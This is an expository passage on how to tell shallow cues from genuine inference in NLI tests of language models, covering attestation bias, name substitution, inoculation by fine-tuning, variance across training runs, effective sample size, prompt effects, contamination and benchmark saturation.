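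RoBERTa hardly needs the premise to label the duration pairs, because it can use the typical length of an event as a cue. For example, one hypothesis is that "the saying" took less than an hour, which is true of nearly anything a person says. Part of its 91.5% accuracy comes from the hypothesis templates, since choosing the most common label for each template already scores 80.2%. The rest may reflect knowledge about events, but a model that uses only this knowledge isn't inferring anything from the premise.

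A model can also guess the answer from the order templates. In TempEval3, ten of the possible relations between two events make "X started before Y ended" true, but only one makes "X ended before Y started" true. Still, adding the premise raises the score by 26 points on TimeBank-Dense, so the model must be using it there. The drop on TempEval3 looks like failed training, since the model given both premise and hypothesis scores the same as always giving one fixed answer.

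Explicit times leave models less room to guess from typical events. *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras, 2021) tests models on pairs generated from 71 events. Each premise gives the time of an event, and the hypothesis puts that event before or after another time. Models trained on MNLI captured basic order but did not thoroughly capture how time expressions relate. This fits the results on LoNLI's birth-year templates, where the models tested gave the same answer whatever the years were.

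### Space and familiar objects

Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023) built *SpaceNLI* from 160 patterns, which they based on examples in the linguistic literature and their own variations on them. A program filled each pattern with 200 combinations of nouns, which gave 32,000 pairs.

| What the pattern tests | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thing is in the place | Mary has hidden the cup behind the cabinet. | The cup is not in the cabinet. | Entailment |
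| Movement | John threw the ball at the box. | The ball went into the box. | Neutral |
| Direction from a viewpoint | From where John stands, the bin is to the right of the tree. | From there, the tree is to the right of the bin. | Contradiction |
| Position without a viewpoint | The cat is between the house and the fence, and also between the fence and the tree. | The cat is between the house and the tree. | Contradiction |

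To solve the last pair, a reader has to picture everything in a line. The fence is on one side of the cat, so the house and the tree must both be on the other.

Seven models that averaged over 90% on SNLI and MNLI scored 54–67% on SpaceNLI. Patterns with "between" were especially hard, at 41.6% on average, compared with 54.1% for the other patterns about positions that don't depend on a viewpoint.

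The cue to watch for is the familiarity of the objects. Cups are often in cabinets, so a model could judge the hypothesis about the cup by what is usual and ignore "behind". Average accuracy can hide such dependence on particular nouns, as it did with the professions in LoNLI's templates. Abzianidze and colleagues therefore also report pattern accuracy:

pattern accuracy at t = patterns with at least a share t of their examples right / all patterns

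The most accurate model, a version of DeBERTa, labelled 66.5% of the pairs correctly but got at least 95% of the examples right on only 44.4% of the patterns. ALBERT labelled 57.8% of the pairs correctly but reached the 95% threshold on 48.1% of the patterns. On the pattern about the hidden cup, RoBERTa's probability for the correct label averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across examples that differed only in their nouns. This shows that the nouns affect RoBERTa's predictions, but not that familiarity is the reason.

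The correct inference can depend on the nouns. For example, two buildings opposite each other are not far apart, but a person opposite a cat might be. The program therefore restricts which nouns can fill each slot. When annotators checked examples from the validated patterns, they unanimously confirmed the intended label for 97% of them.

### Saying yes because the hypothesis is true

A model's training text may already state, or attest, the hypothesis it is given. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this makes models answer "entailment" regardless of the premise. They call this tendency attestation bias.

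LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B were prompted with four solved examples. Most of the experiments use 1,784 sentence pairs from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which both sentences name the same two things and only the relation between them differs. Half the pairs are entailments that hold in only one direction. For instance, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but owning a company doesn't entail having bought it.

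The researchers first asked each model, without the premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted the hypothesis as attested if the model answered "true". They relied on the model's answers because they couldn't search the training data.

They then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. In one example, they changed the premise that George Bush was governor of Texas to say that he resided there, and kept the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The new premises should hardly ever entail the hypotheses, so nearly every "entailment" answer is an error.

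GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so the error was 2.2 times as likely when the hypothesis was attested. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. These can't explain the whole gap. GPT-3.5's other results imply that it classed about three-quarters of the hypotheses as true, so even if all the accidental entailments were in that group, they would make up only about 13% of it. But the experiment doesn't rule out that attested hypotheses also make weaker claims, which follow more easily from any premise.

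McKenna and colleagues also divided the original pairs by whether attestation points to the correct label. They scored each group with the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where attestation pointed to the correct label and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one. LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. GPT-4, which they tested more briefly with a different measure, also did worse where attestation pointed to the wrong label.

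### Changing the names

Another way to separate inference from recall is to replace real names with made-up ones, such as Henrik Solvang and Mount Tarvo in the invented pairs below. The hypothesis is always that the person reached the place.

| Premise | Correct label | Answer from memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| Roald Amundsen planted a flag at the South Pole. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Roald Amundsen set out for the South Pole. | Neutral | Entailment |
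| Ernest Shackleton planted a flag at the South Pole. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Henrik Solvang planted a flag on Mount Tarvo. | Entailment | None |
| Henrik Solvang set out for Mount Tarvo. | Neutral | None |

A model that relies on memory accepts both hypotheses about Amundsen and rejects the one about Shackleton, who never reached the Pole. When the sentences are about Solvang, a model has to use the difference in meaning between planting a flag and setting out.

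McKenna and colleagues made similar changes to Levy/Holt, using placeholders such as "location X" or random real names of the same type. Recall is the percentage of true entailments that a model recognises. The table also gives accuracy, calculated from their recall and precision figures.

| Names | LLaMA: recall / accuracy | GPT-3.5: recall / accuracy | PaLM: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
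| Original | 68.4 / 67 | 92.3 / 68 | 76.2 / 74 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 / 68 | 75.7 / 68 | 50.8 / 69 |
| Rare names | 63.8 / 64 | 66.5 / 66 | 58.7 / 66 |
| Common names | 53.7 / 64 | 55.3 / 65 | 52.4 / 65 |

GPT-3.5's recall dropped by 37 points when common names replaced the original ones, but its accuracy dropped by only about three. With the original names, it answered "entailment" for 92% of the entailments and 56% of the non-entailments. With common names, the figures were 55% and 25%. The original names made GPT-3.5 answer "entailment" more often, whether or not that was correct. This supports the idea of attestation bias, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-3.5 handled the meanings of the verbs much worse without the original names.

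McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more training data a model has seen about something, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it. The small differences in accuracy between rare and common names provide little support for this conclusion. Another possible explanation is that the training data contradicts a random claim about a famous person, as with Shackleton. The effect was also smaller on RTE-1, an older dataset with more varied sentences, where common names lowered GPT-3.5's recall from 96.5% to 80.5% and PaLM's from 84.0% to 82.0%.

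Replacing names can also break a pair:

- **The label may depend on the name.** "Ines works in Porto" entails "Ines works in Portugal", but with an invented town the label becomes neutral. The method therefore can't test knowledge of facts about named things.
- **The verb may change its meaning.** Running a company is different from running software. McKenna and colleagues avoid this by replacing each name with one of the same type.
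- **The sentence may become odd.** One of their altered premises has Sloterdijk exporting tons of oatmeal cookies. A model might reject the hypothesis because it is implausible, even though it follows.

### Frequent words as a cue

When placeholders replace names, a model can't easily recall facts about the original names, but it can still use how common the verbs are. General words tend to be more frequent than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "whisper" entails "talk", so answering "entailment" when the hypothesis uses the more frequent expression is a useful heuristic. On random premises with placeholders, the models McKenna and colleagues tested were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was more frequent than the premise.

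Training on NLI data can strengthen this heuristic. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on Levy/Holt. The models scored 8 to 14 points lower where frequency pointed to the wrong label. After fine-tuning on generated entailment pairs, the gap grew to 16 to 25 points, mostly because the models improved on the pairs where the heuristic works.

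### Newer models

Attestation bias persists in more recent open models. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-premise test in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*. Their bias score is the percentage of "entailment" answers for attested hypotheses minus the percentage for unattested ones. The same subtraction gives 22.5 for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study, though the two studies set the models up differently.

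| Model | Few solved examples | With step-by-step reasoning | After counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The counterfactual training uses valid inferences about random names, such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", which entails that he died there. Memorized facts don't help with such pairs, and this training reduced the bias more than step-by-step reasoning did. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that uses the bias instead. The method has a model rewrite the premise as several statements the model treats as true, then combines its answers to the resulting questions.

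There seems to be no published random-premise test of the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from syllogisms. "All roses are plants, and some plants have thorns, so some roses have thorns" is invalid, but a model may accept it because the conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did better when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning often fails to fix this because the model argues for the believable answer.

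A 2026 competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, measured this content effect directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its English validity test, with 960 syllogisms balanced between valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable, and this scoring rule:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

At 95% accuracy, a content effect of 1 lowers the score from 95 to about 56. One entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), removed the words that refer to the world and had a fixed program judge the remaining structure. In the multilingual test, the content effect on validity fell from 4.16 for a language model alone to zero for the best version of the method. As with replacing names, this shows that the content was interfering. But the program makes the final judgement, so the result doesn't show that the model could ignore the content by itself.

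Leading models also have trouble keeping to an untrue premise in longer answers. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them what would follow from counterfactual premises, and reports "premise drift" rates of 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were open-ended and required long chains of consequences, so the same models may drift much less often when they only have to label a pair of short sentences.

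## When does a low score in a category point to a shallow cue?

A model that scores badly on negation, numbers or space may be following a shallow cue. At least five other causes could also explain the same score, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | What it would look like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow cue | Errors where the cue points to the wrong label | Split the category by the cue |
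| Missing capability | Errors that remain after training on similar examples | Fine-tune on a few examples |
| Unfamiliar wording | Errors on similar sentences without the phenomenon | Add such sentences |
| Wrong or disputed labels | Many people choose the model's answer | Collect more human labels |
| A second phenomenon in the same pair | Errors mostly where it is also present | Remove it and test again |
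| Chance | A different score in another training run or on other templates | Repeat the test |

Several explanations for a low score can be true at once. A model that can't handle negation still has to choose a label, so it may use the word "not" as a cue. Another model may be able to handle negation but make the same errors because it still uses the cue, which worked well in training.

Disputed labels can make a model look worse than it is. In ChaosNLI, 100 people labelled each of about 1,500 difficult MNLI pairs. Madaan and colleagues replaced each pair's original label with the most common label from ChaosNLI, which changed 32% of the labels. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 67.5%, although Mixtral 8x7B's fell from 54.0% to 51.5%. In one pair, the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected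 to like Liddy's "the best". The original label is neutral, but 66 of the 100 people chose entailment. A model that also chose entailment would get a lower score in a category for comparatives.

### Splitting the score by the cue

Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 invented pairs that all contain "not". Half of the pairs are contradictions, and the other half are entailment or neutral. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets the contradictions right.

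| Correct label | Pairs | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Entailment or neutral | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

A second model might score 60% on each half and have the same average, but nothing in its results would suggest that it relies on "not". The average also depends on the share of contradictions in the test. The first model would score 81% if contradictions made up 80% of the pairs, and 39% if they made up 20%.

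The split alone doesn't establish that "not" causes the errors. The model may answer "contradiction" too often whatever the sentence says, or it may find the entailment and neutral pairs hard for some other reason. To rule out these explanations, we need control pairs that have the same labels and similar wording but no negation. For example, the premise "The museum did not open on Monday" entails the hypothesis "The museum stayed shut on Monday". A control could keep the hypothesis and change the premise to "The museum was closed on Monday", which also entails it. The control for a contradiction could pair the new premise with "The museum opened on Monday".

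| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "not" | 95% | 25% |
| Controls, if "not" is the cause | 80% | 85% |
| Controls, if the model just prefers "contradiction" | 95% | 25% |

In the second row, adding "not" raises accuracy on contradictions and sharply lowers it on the other pairs, as we would expect if the model relied on the cue. In the third row, negation makes no difference. If most of the 75 wrong answers are "neutral" rather than "contradiction", as in Naik and colleagues' negation test, the model may be using a different heuristic.

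Real models can show accuracy gaps just as large. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the 100 BERT models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* averaged 96% on examples where the heuristic gives the right answer and 28% on examples where it doesn't. The two halves are the same size, so the overall average is an unremarkable 62%.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A split can show that a model follows a cue, but not whether the model could do anything else. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to investigate this. The method is to take a model trained on an ordinary dataset such as MNLI, train it a little further on examples from the challenge set, and then test it on new examples from both datasets.

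| Outcome | Challenge set | Original test set | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Stays low | Stays high | The model can't adapt to these examples |
| 3 | May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their artefacts or balance of labels |

Liu and colleagues applied this method to five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, using ESIM and Decomposable Attention. On the word overlap and negation tests, fine-tuning on 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data, closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap with no real loss on MNLI. The models had probably done badly on these tests because MNLI contains nothing like "and true is true".

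Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words or very long premises. Giving ESIM access to individual letters didn't help with the misspellings either, so the weakness wasn't only in how the model represents words. The result for long premises is less informative, because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on them before the extra training.

On the number test, 100 examples closed ESIM's entire gap but substantially lowered its MNLI score. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that a program with three rules could score over 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of the examples have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those share one label. ESIM may have replaced one set of shallow cues with another.

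The same could happen when both scores end up high. Naik and colleagues' retrained model had learned to ignore just one phrase. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises a similar concern for question answering, that extra training may fit a model to the challenge set's artefacts. So a quick recovery is good evidence that the model can learn to answer these examples, but weak evidence that it has acquired the capability, unless it also does well on templates left out of the extra training.

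A lack of improvement is ambiguous too, because more examples might have helped. The method also needs reasonably balanced labels. Every example in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model could get them all right by always answering "contradiction". Liu and colleagues left this test out of their main analysis.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables. The model's accuracy improved on the harder altered examples but fell on the original test sets. Reporting only the first result would make the training look more successful than it was.

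### One model, 100 training runs

For *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, but their scores on some HANS templates varied widely. The table covers the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

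| Premise / hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
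| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original HANS study was at the bottom of a wide range of scores across runs. The failure on passives is much more consistent, since no run scored above 4%. A single run can't show whether a low score would recur in other runs.

Averaging a few runs helps only somewhat. Scores on swapped subjects and objects have a standard deviation of 17 points, so even the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 8 points. The variation may also reflect two kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the 100 models into those that made some use of syntax and those that treated sentences almost as bags of words. The weights of the two groups lay in separate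 regions of weight space.

On MNLI itself, all 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. The pair about Liddy's campaign is one of the 526. Repeating the training helps to rule out chance as the cause of an error, but an error that every model makes can still come from a disputed label.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found similar instability in more models and test sets, using ten runs of each model. They explain it by how errors occur together. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. For N examples, the variance of accuracy across runs is:

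Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σ Var(Cᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)]

The first sum measures how unstable individual answers are. The second adds up, over every pair of examples, how strongly the two answers change together. If answers were independent, the second sum would be zero and random changes would mostly cancel out. The table compares BERT's actual standard deviation, in percentage points, with the standard deviation the first sum alone would give.

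| Test set | Actual | If answers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| EQUATE, real text | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Number stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The HANS figure is about 15 times what it would be if the answers were independent. By this measure, its 30,000 examples are about as stable as 130 independent ones. Answers to HANS examples from the same template tend to change together. The least stable test sets are mostly built from templates or rules, and sets made from real text are more stable.

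Choosing the best version of a model doesn't solve the problem. Accuracy on MNLI during training is a poor predictor of accuracy on HANS or the number test. Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the version that did best on part of the challenge set. On the number test, this raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2%, but the standard deviation was still 2.64 points. On the word overlap test, the standard deviation grew from 0.88 to 2.70 points. They recommend reporting results from several runs and both parts of the variance.

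### How much information is in 20,000 template examples?

Examples from one template are not independent, even for a single trained model. They share a sentence structure, so a model that gets one right will often get the others right. Survey statisticians have a correction for similar situations, such as interviews with several people from the same household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to AI tests. For templates of equal size, it gives:

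effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of examples, m is the number per template, and r is the correlation between right answers within a template. If r is 0, the examples are independent. If r is 1, the model gets either all or none of a template's examples right, so each template provides only one observation.

Suppose a category has 20 templates with 1,000 examples each, and the correlation between results on examples from the same template is r = 0.5. The 20,000 examples then give about as much information as 40 independent ones, since 20,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 40.

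| Templates | Examples per template | Total | r | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 396 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 20 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples per template adds almost no information, while using ten times as many templates gives about ten times as much. For a score of 60%, the usual 95% margin of error would be 0.7 points with 20,000 independent examples and about 15 points with 40.

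A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a high value is realistic. Many of RoBERTa's scores on individual LoNLI templates are close to 0% or 100%, which implies a correlation near 1.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the results. They need enough clusters, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that the usual confidence intervals can fail for small test sets with related questions. With 20 templates, even the 15-point margin is a rough guide.

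The correction matters for conclusions about negation in general, because the templates are a small sample of the ways to express it. For the same reason, a gap between the two halves of a negation category is more convincing if it appears in most of the templates than if it comes from only three. The correction matters less for a claim about one template, where 1,000 examples can show precisely how accuracy varies with the words in the slots.

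### Prompts and label definitions

A prompted model doesn't need a new training run for each test, but its score can change with the prompt. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on the same SNLI pairs with four instructions. One was neutral, and the others drew attention to entailment, contradiction or uncertainty. These are the results for two of the models.

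| Emphasis of the prompt | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Contradictions Mistral 7B recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 62.4% | 18.7% |
| Entailment | 83.0% | 61.4% | 5.4% |
| Contradiction | 86.4% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| Uncertainty | 75.4% | 52.0% | 1.2% |

With the uncertainty prompt, Mistral 7B would score very low on any category made up mostly of contradictions, even if it could handle "not". Qwen3-4B was steadier, but its answers to 24% of the pairs still changed with the prompt. Solved examples can have a similar effect. In Dikaios and colleagues' study, prompts with one solved example generally worked best when that example's label was entailment.

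Researchers can partly correct for a model's preference for one label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the score a model gives each label and subtract that label's average score over all items. After they removed the nouns from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one label for 87% of them. Without the correction, it seemed to have kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but the corrected figure was 49%. The correction needs the model's scores for each label, which some companies don't provide.

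Models don't always follow label definitions given in the prompt, though definitions seem useful because "neutral" has an unusual meaning in NLI. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on e-SNLI with correct definitions and with definitions swapped between labels. The table gives the Matthews correlation with the original labels.

| Model | Correct definitions | Swapped definitions, average |
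|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With three equally common labels, a model that perfectly followed the swapped definitions would match the original labels only about 20% of the time, worse than guessing. The small drops suggest that the models mostly relied on what they had already learned about the label names. GPT-4 also scored 0.83 with slightly wrong definitions, such as one that called a hypothesis entailed if it was *possibly* true. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may follow definitions better. Still, a model that does badly on implicature may be applying the meaning of "entailment" it had already learned instead of the definition in the prompt.

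The order of the options can also matter. The NLI prompt in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines all three labels and randomly reassigns the letters A, B and C for every pair, so a preference for one letter can't consistently favour one label.

### Test items in the training data

A model that saw a test item in training may remember the answer. Such contamination usually raises scores, so it is more likely to hide a weakness than to create the appearance of one. It can also distort comparisons between categories, because a model may have seen an old public test many times and never seen a new one.

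The available evidence suggests that contamination has little effect on scores on the standard datasets. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that the scores hardly changed when they left out test items that shared eight-token sequences with the training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo 2, an earlier version of one of the models they tested. They found the premises of over 70% of the pairs in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI and of 21% of MNLI pairs, but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses.

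Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then checked whether models coped better with damaged text when its premise had appeared in the training data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. But searches for exact matches miss reworded copies, and the training data of most leading models is not public, so these results can't rule out contamination in those models.

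New test items are a better safeguard. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis based theirs on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. All eight language models scored 93–98% on the pairs written to avoid the best-known cues in hypotheses. The pairs were easy, because the researchers kept only those whose intended label volunteers had confirmed. Even so, the models can draw many inferences without such cues, although the study also found that cues help them. A model's use of a cue therefore doesn't show that it lacks the capability.

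### Do inference tests still separate strong models?

If every strong model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer rank them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this discriminative saturation. The 2024 models in *Lost in Inference* had not reached that point. Larger Llama and Mistral models clearly beat smaller ones on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and Adversarial NLI, and none exceeded 70% on Adversarial NLI. But *LOGicalThought* (2025) suggests that standard NLI tests may no longer distinguish between modern models, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o did so well in a pilot study with contracts and biomedical texts.

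Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results from November 2026 show a different problem with MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% |

These models still get different scores on MNLI, but the differences hardly reflect ability. A seven-billion-parameter model scores 17 points higher than Grok 4.7, which has the best score on Adversarial NLI. Disputed labels, biases toward particular answers and different criteria for what counts as neutral could all contribute. Adversarial NLI ranks the models more plausibly and separates the two OLMo models, which score almost the same on MNLI. Grok's scores come from only 400 items per task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro might do better with reasoning switched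 on.

Open-ended questions leave more room for strong models to differ. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. The questions cover logical inference, linguistic analysis and literary analysis, and people graded each answer against an expert's. On the 222 questions used in the main comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9% and Gemma 4 31B 51.1%.

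LALA therefore distinguishes between strong models, but it isn't an NLI test in the usual sense, and its category scores should be read with the same caution. The models averaged 45.3% on logic, 39.2% on linguistics and 36.9% on texts. The categories overlap, and each score is for the whole answer, which may require other skills too. Predicate logic has only three questions. Some zeros are also unrelated to language, because Claude Fable 5 returned no answer to six questions.

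In one question, an argument moves from the past to the future, so it doesn't follow the valid pattern it resembles. Thirteen of the 17 models got partial credit, usually for recognising the pattern without explaining the change of tense. A single label could not have shown which part of the problem they had solved.

But marking such answers is harder than checking a label. The human markers could see the models' names, and each answer had only one human score. Foster and colleagues also had two language models mark answers to reworded versions of the questions. One of them, Qwen3 14B, gave full marks to an explanation of a joke even though the explanation relied on a vinyl record nobody had mentioned. Some rewordings also changed the task. For instance, one replaced a "Miltonic sonnet", which has a particular form, with a sonnet inspired by Milton. Rewording can help test whether unfamiliar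 wording caused an error, but only if someone checks that the task is unchanged.

The models did especially badly on questions with misleading premises or altered wording, averaging 25.4%. Foster and colleagues observe that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the text. The models may have relied on a heuristic, or they may have lacked the knowledge of literature or philosophy that some of these questions require. Asking the same questions about the unaltered passages would help separate the two explanations, just as pairs without "not" do for negation.
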